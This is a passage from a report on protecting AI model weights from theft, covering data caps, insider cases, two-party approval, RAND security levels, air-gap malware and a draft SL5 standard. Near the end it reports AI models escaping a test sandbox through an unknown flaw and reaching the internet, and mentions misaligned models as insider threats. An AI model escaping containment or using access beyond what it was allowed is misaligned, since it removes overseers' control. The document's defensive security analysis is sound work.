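The first change cuts the most traffic, but it helps only if data cannot leave the storage by an uncapped route. If outsiders can still download files from the storage, the laboratory has only stopped measuring 600 GB of traffic a day. The effect of the final step is the least certain, because nobody knows how much the traffic will shrink until someone inspects it. Anthropic's experience suggests that this inspection is useful even before the cap is tight enough to stop an attacker.

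Even a cap of 10 GB a day offers little protection for smaller models. The 20 GB research model in the laptop example shrinks to about 1.25 GB after 16-fold compression, and a thief using the whole cap could take it in three hours. Stealing a fine-tuned model can require even less data, because many researchers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which store the changes separately from the original weights. A typical adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 table of weights holds 1/256 as many numbers as the table. If the original model is public, or the thief already has it, the thief needs only the adapter. A laboratory should therefore calculate the cap for the smallest file it needs to protect, and use other controls if that cap is unworkable.

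### The dispute among RAND's experts

These differences may explain much of the disagreement over output limits that RAND recorded in 2024. RAND didn't publish either side's reasoning, but each side is right about some systems. An inference server that sends out mostly text can have a cap far below the size of its model, but a research cluster that holds the same model and sends out a terabyte of miscellaneous data a day would first have to rebuild much of its network.

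Compression of stolen data gives skeptics of data caps a stronger case than they had in 2024, because a cap that looked safe may then delay an attacker by only a day or two. A laboratory can offset 16-fold compression by making the cap 16 times lower, but the lower cap would harm research. Better compression of legitimate text strengthens the case for caps, mainly on inference servers.

The supporters' case has since grown somewhat stronger, because Anthropic has adopted bandwidth limits and the SL5 draft relies on them. But this isn't independent confirmation, since Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers by Rinberg and colleagues, and the SL5 Task Force thanks Warr and several other Anthropic staff for contributing to its draft. No laboratory has published a cap, a record of the work it blocked, or the result of an attempted theft in a test. Until one does, the argument for caps on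 research clusters rests on sound arithmetic and an untested belief that laboratories can get their ordinary traffic low enough.

### Secrets too small for a cap

A cap does almost nothing to protect valuable information that takes up little space. The 2,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would fit several times into a 10 GB daily allowance. A model's architecture, the structure of the network before training, is also small, and RAND notes that an engineer can memorize it and leave with it.

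Research ideas are the most important case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights fit in a few lines of code, and that a thief may learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A cap on outgoing data low enough to block a few lines of code would block all communication.

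They mainly recommend dividing up the knowledge so that fewer people and machines hold a complete insight. This is harder than guarding weights, because ideas spread through documents, chats and meetings, and researchers need to discuss them to make progress. The experts they consulted rated leaks through people and poor procedures as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs. Many of these leaks are accidental, such as when an employee says too much at a conference.

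A data cap gives ideas some indirect protection, since stolen weights can reveal techniques used to make them. It can't stop the theft of cloud keys, which are small enough to leave under any cap.

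## Determined insiders with privileged access

People run every control on a research cluster. They install the sandbox software, approve new allowlist entries, hold the keys to encrypted storage and maintain the log server. If one of them decides to steal the model weights, the laboratory is relying on controls that the thief helps run.

Privileged insiders differ from the attackers covered so far because they can change the controls themselves. A malicious package can send data out only through a gap in the allowlist, but a network administrator can add an entry to it. Linwei Ding's uploads at Google left records that he had no power over, whereas the administrator of a log server can delete such records. Strengthening a sandbox does not stop someone who can change its settings. The theft may also look like ordinary work, since administrators add allowlist entries and copy backups every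 week.

The laboratory can use the route inventory described earlier to find these people quickly. For each control, the laboratory asks whether one person could switch it off alone and whether anyone else would find out. In the illustrative cluster, 12 administrators run both their own network and its log, and any of them could probably switch off a control unnoticed.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's development network

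Joshua Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 as a software developer in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds hacking tools. The center kept its tools on DevLAN, a development network separate from the agency's main network. For a time, Schulte also helped administer a server there.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (2024) summarizes the trial evidence. In April 2016 Schulte gave himself administrator rights over a project from which managers had removed him. They noticed, warned him and moved administrator rights from the developers to another division. But Schulte had already secretly opened an administrator session, which stayed open. On April 20, after his colleagues had left, he used the session to restore his rights and copy his CIA center's entire archive of tools from the backups. He then returned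 the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

The CIA learned of the theft on March 7, 2017, ten and a half months later, because WikiLeaks began publishing the files. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), a partly redacted internal review, found that DevLAN had no monitoring of user activity and no robust auditing of its servers. Users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable media. Investigators could only estimate that the thief took between 180 GB and 34 TB. They admitted that if a state had received the files and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known about the theft. Yet DevLAN had passed its security accreditation and met every agency requirement of the time, so a laboratory should not take a passed audit as evidence that it could catch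 its own administrators.

The review also contains rare evidence on whether size protects data in a real theft. A folder called Gold held the final versions of the tools and took up several terabytes. The CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because its size made it harder to export. This only weakly supports the idea behind capping outbound data, because Gold was also better protected than the rest, and a few more terabytes would hardly have been an obstacle if the thief really took 34 TB.

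A judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison in February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that most of the sentence was for the leak. The rest was for possession of child sexual abuse images and other crimes.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells hacking tools to the US government and selected allies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026), he stole eight components of these tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer.

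TechCrunch (2025) described Trenchant's network as air-gapped. According to the security news site Zero Day, Williams downloaded the files to a portable hard drive at offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved them to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to himself or his company. When the FBI interviewed him in July 2025, he said the most likely way to steal code without setting off an alarm was to copy it to a phone or an external drive. Two months later, he admitted doing this when agents confronted him with their evidence.

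By then the thefts had gone on for about three years. Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He admitted costing his employer $35 million.

### Which controls would have changed the outcome

Both networks were isolated, so default-deny egress would have added little. The table compares it with other controls that a research cluster might have.

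| Control | Schulte | Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandbox | No effect, because he used administrator rights | No effect, because he used his normal access |
| Default-deny egress | Little effect on a network that was already separate | Little effect on a portable drive |
| Closing open sessions when rights end | Would probably have prevented the theft of April 20 | No effect |
| Second approval to restore rights or open backups | Would probably have prevented it, if he could not switch the rule off | Useful only if it covered copying files he was allowed to read |
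| Blocking portable storage | Might have prevented it | Would have closed the route he used |
| Logs that the thief could not edit | Could have revealed the theft much sooner | Useful only if they recorded the drive and someone checked |

The entry on portable storage is uncertain for Schulte because the Justice Department does not explain in its account how the files got from the office to his home. The CIA's finding about removable media suggests that he used a drive.

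Closing open sessions is the cheapest control in the table. Schulte's managers correctly decided to revoke his rights, but doing so did not end the session he was already using. RAND addresses this at SL3, where nobody has persistent access and staff must renew their permissions regularly.

Williams was harder to stop because he was a senior manager. A ban on portable drives would have closed his route only if he could not grant himself an exception. Exceptions to rules like this need approval from someone who does not report to the person asking.

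### Two-party authorization

Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required this for access to model weights. Changes to sandbox and egress rules need it just as much, because an administrator who can open a new network route alone may be able to wait for a job to load the weights and then send them out without ever requesting access to them. Two-party authorization should therefore also cover new allowlist entries, higher data caps, new storage permissions, changes to logging, and changes to the list of people who may approve any of these.

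At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and calls it critical that nobody can bypass this. Its examples of bypasses are a button that forces a change through and direct access to files that staff normally edit through a controlled tool. An emergency override is also a bypass, but a laboratory probably needs one because a fault may need fixing before a second approver is available. The override can alert several people at once when someone uses it, and expire within the hour.

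The most common failure is likely to be an approver who doesn't read the request. Someone who approves 30 routine changes a day will probably approve a thirty-first that looks similar. Fewer requests help, as does a short, plain description of what each change would allow. An attacker who controls two employees' computers can also supply both approvals without either employee knowing. To counter this, RAND's SL4 calls for a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so that other people can see it and object.

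The delay also helps against two people acting together, who otherwise defeat the rule completely. Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 Standard, build on a NIST control that suggests rotating the approvers, which makes it harder for a thief to choose an accomplice. For operations on the weights, they also require one approver from the most closely vetted group of staff. They recommend enforcing the rule cryptographically, for example by splitting a key between the two people, so that an administrator who controls the approval software still doesn't have the whole key.

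The SL5 draft treats a misaligned model as a distinct form of insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to that threat. If AI agents review changes on a cluster, two copies of the same model should not count as two parties, because an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other.

### Separate owners for the network, storage and logs

Separation of duties divides the controls among teams so that no single team can steal the weights alone. For example, the network team might be able to open a route but not read the weights, while the storage team has the reverse permissions. A third team keeps the logs, which the other two cannot edit.

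The logs are the most urgent part to separate, because they reveal misuse of everything else. At SL2, RAND calls for logs that staff can add to but not change. At SL4, it calls for hardware to enforce this, such as a one-way link that carries each record to an otherwise isolated network. Schulte could not have deleted records held on such a network. But this only protects records that machines send. An administrator may still be able to stop a machine from sending them, so a sudden break in the records should also raise an alarm.

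The weak point of this arrangement is usually the system that manages accounts. Somebody who can reset passwords may be able to log in as a member of the storage team and then as a member of the network team. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) describes a New Jersey infrastructure engineer who deleted administrator accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin from his employer. He received 32 months in prison. His crime was extortion rather than theft, but the same power over accounts would let someone impersonate the owners of other controls. Physical security keys that the account team cannot replace alone would limit this risk.

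Separation also fails if the teams cooperate in a theft, or if one person covers for an absent colleague and keeps the extra permissions afterward. A small laboratory may not have enough qualified people for three teams. It could hand the logs to an outside company, but it would then have to trust that company too.

### Caps enforced in hardware

RAND suggests enforcing SL4's hardware caps with equipment such as low-bandwidth cables, and limiting the combined traffic on all outgoing connections to perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For the illustrative cluster that would be 100 GB a year, so even the 125 GB compressed copy would take 15 months to transfer out. An insider could not raise this limit through software and would have to enter the data center and replace the equipment.

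An insider therefore needs physical access to defeat a hardware cap. Someone who can reach the machines may be able to change a cable or, like Williams, connect a drive. RAND's SL4 measures include removing or sealing USB ports and banning phones and laptops near the machines. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present in secured areas at all times. Two colluding technicians would satisfy that rule, but RAND also wants guards and digital systems to keep out any individual or pair without further approval.

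Complete models need a separate route, for which RAND's SL3 requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each copy.

### Using the weights without copying them

The measures above make access harder to misuse, while RAND's SL3 interfaces limit what that access includes. Even authorized staff are not allowed to read the weight files directly and must work in one of three ways.

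The security team reviews and approves a small set of functions that use the weights without revealing them. For a finished model, a function might accept text and return the model's answer. For fine-tuning, RAND proposes two functions. The first runs data through the model and returns the last layer's results. The second accepts gradients for that layer, which measure how changes in its results would affect the model's error, and returns gradients for the input data. These let a researcher adapt the model's behavior without seeing its weights.

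This works only if the reviewers recognize every function that could leak. A program can collect all the weights by repeatedly calling a harmless-looking function that returns one at a time. Approved functions may also leak in combination, and Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. An insider on the review team could also deliberately approve a leaky function.

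Researchers can upload any code to a server that holds the weights, but the server limits how much output they get back. RAND gives the example of capping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. It also suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most.

These two figures conflict. For a 1 TB model, 1 percent is 10 GB a year, but one researcher's allowance is 12 GB a year and 50 allowances total 600 GB. The difference matters most when people work together. In the illustrative cluster, one researcher would need more than ten years to take the compressed copy and two would need more than five, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two and a half months. The server therefore also needs a cap on the total, and the person who creates accounts should not be able to change either limit.

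In an **isolated room**, researchers can run any code and see unlimited output on machines with no outside connections, but no storage device may enter or leave. RAND calls this approach promising for the most flexible work, though costly and hard to scale. The approach assumes that people cannot carry much out in their heads or on paper. Schulte's and Williams's employers had isolated networks, but Williams could still carry a drive in and out. Unless people are searched for storage devices at the door, this interface gives a privileged insider more freedom than the other two.

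All three interfaces constrain researchers more than they constrain the administrator of the underlying machine, who may be able to read the weights from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps the weights encrypted, holds the key itself, and decrypts them only for approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on its importance, but in 2024 RAND judged the versions for AI chips not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host's main processor, and vendors do not claim that commercial products resist physical attacks. Confidential computing also shifts trust to whoever approves the code, so code approval needs two parties too.

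RAND acknowledges that much existing research software fits none of the three interfaces. Popular tools for debugging and interpretability give their users the full weights.

### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the model weights. Some strongly asserted that the weights could not be secure unless that number was cut sharply, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

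RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to access the output-limited server, 50 to access the isolated network and 20 to make copies. As an illustration, suppose each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights. The chance that at least one person is willing would then be about 10% in a group of 100 and 2% in a group of 20.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would steal | Chance that at least two would |
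|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 33% | 6.1% |

If one person can copy the weights alone, cutting access from 400 people to 20 reduces the risk from 33 percent to 2 percent, which supports the experts who wanted a small group. A working two-party rule reduces the risk to about 6 percent with all 400 people and to half a percent with 100, which supports their opponents, provided the rule cannot be bypassed. But these figures assume that insiders act independently, so they understate the risk under the two-party rule. Friends may share a grievance, one thief can recruit another, and a foreign government can recruit both.

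Much of the dispute depends on what "access" means. A limit in the low tens is sensible for people who can copy the full weights, and RAND's figure of 20 is close to that. The same limit would be hard to justify for researchers who can only send text to a model through a reviewed function. RAND suggests that tighter interfaces reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

A count of people with access to the weights has to include administrators who could reach them, even if they never use them in their work. The CIA reviewed its privileged users frequently, but only on its main network, so it missed people with similar powers on systems like DevLAN. A laboratory makes the same mistake if it lists 20 approved researchers but leaves out the people who run its storage.

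A smaller group is also easier to vet. RAND's SL3 calls for extensive screening every six months of anyone with access to the weights. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, others had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. The CIA likewise concluded that it had failed to act on warning signs in a coordinated way. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough for SL5 without government help. In a very small group, though, the same few people approve each other's requests every day, so they may stop checking them, and there is hardly anyone to rotate in.

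### Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

A laboratory can also set a security standard that does not cover attacks by privileged insiders. Anthropic did this with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's similarly named SL3, which includes insiders. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, and wrote that it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

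An update to the policy that month had excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. The term "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition is based on access, not skill. It covers any insider, however unskilled, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised controls against insiders without this access.

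The policy still covered corporate espionage teams, and a critic argued in a public online discussion that Anthropic was therefore breaking its own commitment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their data centers. The critic argued that an executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights from a machine in the company's own building, and that current hardware would not reliably prevent this. The critic considered such a theft unlikely, but pointed out that the policy made no exception for unlikely attackers. Most readers would also take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, so the policy's exclusion of insiders would not apply to cloud providers' employees.

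Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Another employee first answered that the threat was out of scope. He later explained that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to systems instead. On his reading, a cloud technician who can touch a machine but has no authorized access to the weights is in scope, and he believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people. A third participant defended the providers, saying that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data. The critic answered that attackers with physical possession of hardware have a long history of defeating such designs.

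The discussion did not settle whether Anthropic met its standard, because outsiders cannot inspect the machines. The criticism of the wording is stronger, because two employees of the same company gave answers that are hard to reconcile, and one of them later read the wording differently than he had in his first reply. The critic estimated that the definition based on systems would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers had expected it to exclude 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, but this left open how many could reach the machines.

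After the dispute, Anthropic kept the exclusion in its February and April 2026 documents. RAND's SL3 avoids the ambiguity about cloud staff by barring all third-party services from accessing the weights, but a laboratory that rents its machines would struggle to comply. Such a laboratory can at least publish which roles its security standard covers, including the cloud provider's administrators and technicians as well as its own.

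## State operators with zero-days

A state intelligence service can attack an AI laboratory by compromising a product that thousands of organizations use and then choosing which of them to pursue, or by planning an operation against that laboratory alone. Egress controls work much better against the broad campaign. Its malware has to run on networks the attackers have never seen, so it usually relies on something most networks allow, such as an outbound connection. Attackers who target one laboratory can adapt to whatever it blocks.

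### SolarWinds, a broad campaign

In late 2020 the US government learned that attackers had put a backdoor in Orion, a SolarWinds program that organizations use to manage their networks. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021), the agency that helps protect civilian government networks, said that the malicious software potentially reached nearly 18,000 organizations but that the attackers activated the backdoor in far fewer. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the suspected Russian campaign got into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies through Orion and other software, which is less than 1 percent of the number exposed.

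Wyden asked whether firewalls in front of the Orion servers could have stopped the malware. CISA agreed that a firewall that blocked all outgoing connections to the internet "would have neutralized the malware." It had seen victims' firewalls block the malware's connection attempts, with no further exploitation afterward. The blocked attempts are the stronger evidence, because the attackers could not use the backdoor without contacting it. The lack of further exploitation is weaker evidence. The attackers left most exposed networks alone anyway, so the firewalls may not have been why these networks escaped further harm.

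CISA added that this measure would not work against every type of intrusion, and that some agencies might need outgoing connections. But according to Wyden's letter, SolarWinds' chief executive had said that Orion servers had no reason to contact unknown servers. CISA's statement is also about a firewall that blocks all outgoing connections. An allowlist that includes a shared host such as GitHub gives weaker protection, as the Trivy attack showed.

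A default-deny rule can block malware without recognizing it, which was valuable here because detection had failed. EINSTEIN, the government's system for detecting intrusions at the edges of agency networks, relies partly on known signs of an attack, and nobody knew the signs of this attack. CISA wrote that commercial tools designed to work without such signs also missed it.

A firewall in front of the Orion servers could help only if it blocked the attackers early. Once inside, they abused the systems that manage identities and took email from Microsoft's cloud service. The firewall would not have stopped those downloads because they came from Microsoft's data centers.

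Orion is management software, so a laboratory would run it on its administrators' servers rather than in research jobs. Neither a sandbox around the jobs nor a default-deny rule that covered only the jobs would have stopped the backdoor. In the illustrative cluster, the exposed route would be the administrators' network, which can carry the full weights in 27 minutes and whose log the administrators run themselves. A laboratory that also applies default-deny to that network should expect to stop a campaign like this one at its first step, though a state that particularly wants that laboratory's weights will then try another method.

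### Malware that crosses air gaps

A 2021 review by the security company ESET is the best public record of what states try against isolated networks. It compares all 17 sets of malware then known to have been built for air-gapped networks, some of them 15 years apart. All 17 were designed for espionage, attacked Windows, and used USB drives to carry data across the air gap. ESET attributes them to advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled, long-running groups that usually work for states.

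Most of this malware starts on an ordinary internet-connected computer, which the attackers often infect by email. It then spreads to USB drives that staff plug into that computer and later carry to the isolated network. Stolen files travel back the same way. In rarer cases no connected computer is involved, which suggests that someone on site was helping. About half of the 17 could only carry data out, so the attackers could not send new commands.

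Malware can therefore still reach an air-gapped laboratory on the drives people carry in. More than three quarters of the malware in ESET's review used malicious shortcut files or files that run automatically from a drive. Over ten years Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts, and attackers kept using drives. A ban on drives would have closed that route regardless of which flaws remained. This is good evidence for removing routes of attack before fixing individual flaws.

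The record is probably incomplete. ESET knows three of the 17 only from documents in the Vault 7 leak, the CIA files that Joshua Schulte gave to WikiLeaks. Several others operated for many years before anyone exposed them. Security companies find new malware largely through reports from their products, and products on an isolated network can't send any. Thefts of this kind have continued since the review. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a group called GoldenJackal that used USB drives to steal from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times. Nobody has established whether the group works for a state.

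Research clusters mostly run Linux, which none of the 17 attacked. That is only mildly reassuring, because they probably targeted Windows to match what their victims used. Size gives some protection, since 2 TB is a lot to move on drives that staff happen to carry, but a copy compressed to 125 GB fits on a cheap drive.

Researchers have also shown that malware can send data across an air gap without a drive, through physical effects that nearby equipment can pick up. ESET found no publicly analyzed attack that did this, and it recommends dealing with drives first. That order is right for most laboratories, but it is less certain against the most capable states, because a hidden signal would be harder to discover than a drive and so less likely to appear in a review of known cases. RAND recommends basic protection against such leaks at SL4 and more at SL5, although its experts disagreed widely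 about how feasible these attacks are.

### What one unknown flaw defeats

A zero-day gives an attacker control of one piece of software. What the attacker gains depends on where that software sits.

| Unknown flaw in | What the attacker gains | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The host machine, with any weights and keys on it | Egress controls, if the host cannot change them |
| Internet gateway | A direct connection out | The sandbox, and a hardware cap on the line outside |
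| Package mirror | A connection out through a service that has to stay online | A separate firewall that limits what the mirror may contact |

The mirror is the most awkward of the three because jobs must be able to reach it and it must be able to reach the internet. If only the mirror's own software separates jobs from the internet, one flaw in that software opens a route between them over connections the laboratory has approved. A firewall outside the mirror helps, but only if it runs different software and the mirror's administrator account cannot change it.

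Adding layers helps if they fail for different reasons. RAND considers layers independent only if the security team believes that each would remain secure even if an attacker had completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. A sandbox and a firewall that share an administrator's password are not independent by this definition, even if each is strong.

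The effect of a shared weakness is easy to underestimate. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers are fully independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.5 raised to the number of layers. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the attacker can defeat every layer at once, for example through a flaw in a component they all use. The last column shows fully independent layers against a much stronger attacker, with a 90 percent chance of getting through each one. All the figures are hypothetical.

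| Layers | 50% per layer, independent | 50% per layer, with a 5% shared weakness | 90% per layer, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 29% | 81% |
| 4 | 6% | 11% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 43% |

Going from four layers to eight cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of 16 if the layers are independent, but only by about half with the shared weakness. The stronger attacker still gets through eight independent layers 43 percent of the time. This may be part of why RAND's experts could not agree on whether any system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They were estimating how often a state gets through a good layer, and small differences in that estimate produce very different answers.

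Products from different companies often share components. OpenSSL is a software library that many products use to encrypt internet traffic, and RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws reported in it over nine years. A gateway, a mirror and a log server from three companies could all contain it. For links between sites, the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. But the draft defines "different" by who makes the device, and two makers can build on the same library, so a laboratory should also check which components each device contains.

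### RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5

RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It gives the attackers' supply of zero-days as the reason for the higher numbers. Attackers at SL4 have many, and those at SL5 can produce them quickly. The other requirements most relevant to a research cluster also get stricter.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | Four | Eight |
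| Where the weights are | On physically separate machines with a few defined connections | On a completely isolated network, or inside special tamper-proof hardware |
| Data leaving | Hardware limit, perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year | From the isolated network, at most 50 GB a month by any means |
| Connections to the outside | Through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | Only for uses critical to production |
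| Software | Applications that have passed a security review | Built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Zero-days | Security staff who can find them | A dedicated team that looks for them |

The SL5 figure for outgoing data, 50 GB a month, is less strict than it appears. It allows 600 GB a year, while SL4's limit for the 2 TB of weights in the illustrative cluster is 100 GB a year. A laboratory at SL5 must also meet the SL4 requirements, but SL4's limit applies to continuous connections, and most data leaving an isolated network would leave on disks. At 50 GB a month, a thief could take the 125 GB compressed copy in two and a half months. RAND also says each disk should hold less than a hundredth of the weights, or 20 GB here, so the thief would need at least seven disks.

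The rule that several people must review and approve every disk should stop this. But the reviewers would have to recognize a piece of compressed weights among research results, which is hard if the thief has disguised it. RAND set its figure before Brown and colleagues showed how far a thief can compress a model. A laboratory that adopts the benchmark now would be safer with whichever limit is lower for its own weights.

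The special hardware in the table would store, run and fine-tune the model, but have no function that could output the weights. RAND considered this much more robust than its other approaches because it exposes so little to attack. RAND knew of no such device, and did not resolve how one could support training across many chips or keep weights from leaking through the results. It expected research that needs direct access to the weights, such as some interpretability work, to move to the isolated network.

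In 2024, RAND concluded that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," and that a laboratory would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. Even for SL4, RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the required isolation, and expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software. A year later, the report's lead author, Nevo, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states' priority operations. He estimated that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

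### The draft SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI laboratories. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, which has 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. The draft is meant mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research.

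The draft puts the weights in capped enclaves inside an air-gapped network. Each enclave stays within one building and contains only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training, fine-tuning or interpretability. AI models run experiments in confined environments in the wider network, outside the enclaves, so a model or package that escapes its sandbox would still have to cross an enclave boundary to reach the weights. On an ordinary research cluster, a sandboxed job may run on the same machine as the weights.

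Inside an enclave, the AI chips run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. An attacker who breaks in has to misuse approved code to copy the weights, rather than start a new program. The rule gives less protection when the approved code has a flaw or includes a malicious package that did nothing harmful during testing, so it depends on how carefully staff examine the code before signing it.

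An air-gapped research network also has to take in new data, which can carry an attack. An attacker might, for instance, corrupt a training set or include text that manipulates a model. The draft treats such material as malicious code and keeps all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated checks and human review. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They list this as one of three main open questions, along with encrypted links between distant sites and private companies' vetting of their staff.

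The draft ends with a list of open questions, several of which affect whether anyone can build the design. Suitable chips may not be available in time, and nobody knows whether chips can check the order of approved operations during ordinary training and research. The draft also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how much assurance a laboratory gets from certifying its own facility. The CIA's development network passed its official accreditation before Schulte stole from it, so self-certification deserves at least as much doubt as official accreditation.

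Protecting research ideas at this level would be harder on staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that it could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel, communication and remote work, and that some measures might need government support.

### RAND's inference data center

RAND's August 2026 design for an inference data center, mentioned earlier, is easier to build because the facility only has to run finished models.

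| | Draft SL5 Standard | RAND's inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developing, training and internally using models | Running finished models |
| Software | Can change after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Main protections | Air gap, weight enclaves, signed code | Strict partitions, one-way data links, mathematically verified components |
| Readiness | Aims for 2028 or 2029 | Possible now with proven technology |

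Mathematical verification addresses zero-days more directly than extra layers of defense do. Engineers prove that a component does exactly what its specification says, which rules out many kinds of unknown flaw. The proof doesn't catch mistakes in the specification or flaws in anything the engineers didn't model. Verification is practical only for small components that rarely change, so RAND's design gives each one as few features as possible.

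RAND's claim that such a center can be built today is consistent with its 2024 judgment, because the new design gives up most of what made SL5 so difficult. The design also restricts who may enter, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It is still only a design, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step. A research cluster could borrow some of its parts. A one-way link could carry packages and data in but nothing out, and a small verified device could enforce the limit on outgoing data, but the research code itself changes too often for anyone to verify it.

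### Zero-days without a state

In 2024, RAND judged that a criminal syndicate had a good chance of finding and using an individual zero-day, and it told laboratories to assume from SL3 upward that attackers might have one. AI models have since made such flaws much easier to find. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use. They did so while trying to solve their test problems, without direction from any government.

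OpenAI had a warning before this happened. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected service offline and blocked the flaw it had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and models reached the internet the next day.

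OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, 11 days later. The alert concerned activity within OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, investigators connected it with a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16. The 11-day delay applies only to the July incident. Models in earlier runs had reached the internet on May 26, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around that time. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

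These dates are a rare measurement of how long a well-funded laboratory can take to notice an open route. In the illustrative cluster, a thief limited to 10 GB a day could take 110 GB in 11 days, slightly less than the compressed weights. Without a cap, the package mirror could carry the full weights in 27 minutes. If the thief had been active for the 54 days from May 26 to July 19, even the capped route would have carried the compressed weights four times.

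OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, for detection and response as well as prevention. The June alert supports including response, because the monitoring tool worked and the outcome then depended on one judgment by the people on call. A second team with its own authority to stop the run would have provided another chance to act on the alert.

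OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now applies to models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack. This monitoring is also useless against human intruders, because their reasoning doesn't appear in the laboratory's logs.

OpenAI's next model, Astra, was better still at finding flaws. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported on September 1 that, by the company's assessment, Astra can find and exploit previously unknown flaws without human oversight under the right conditions. In a test built around 20 serious known vulnerabilities, it discovered two zero-days and used them as part of an attack. OpenAI gave only a small group full access to these abilities. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent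 of requests in a cybersecurity evaluation, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals limit what outside customers can do with the model, but they offer less protection to a research cluster where staff may switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, as OpenAI had in the July tests.

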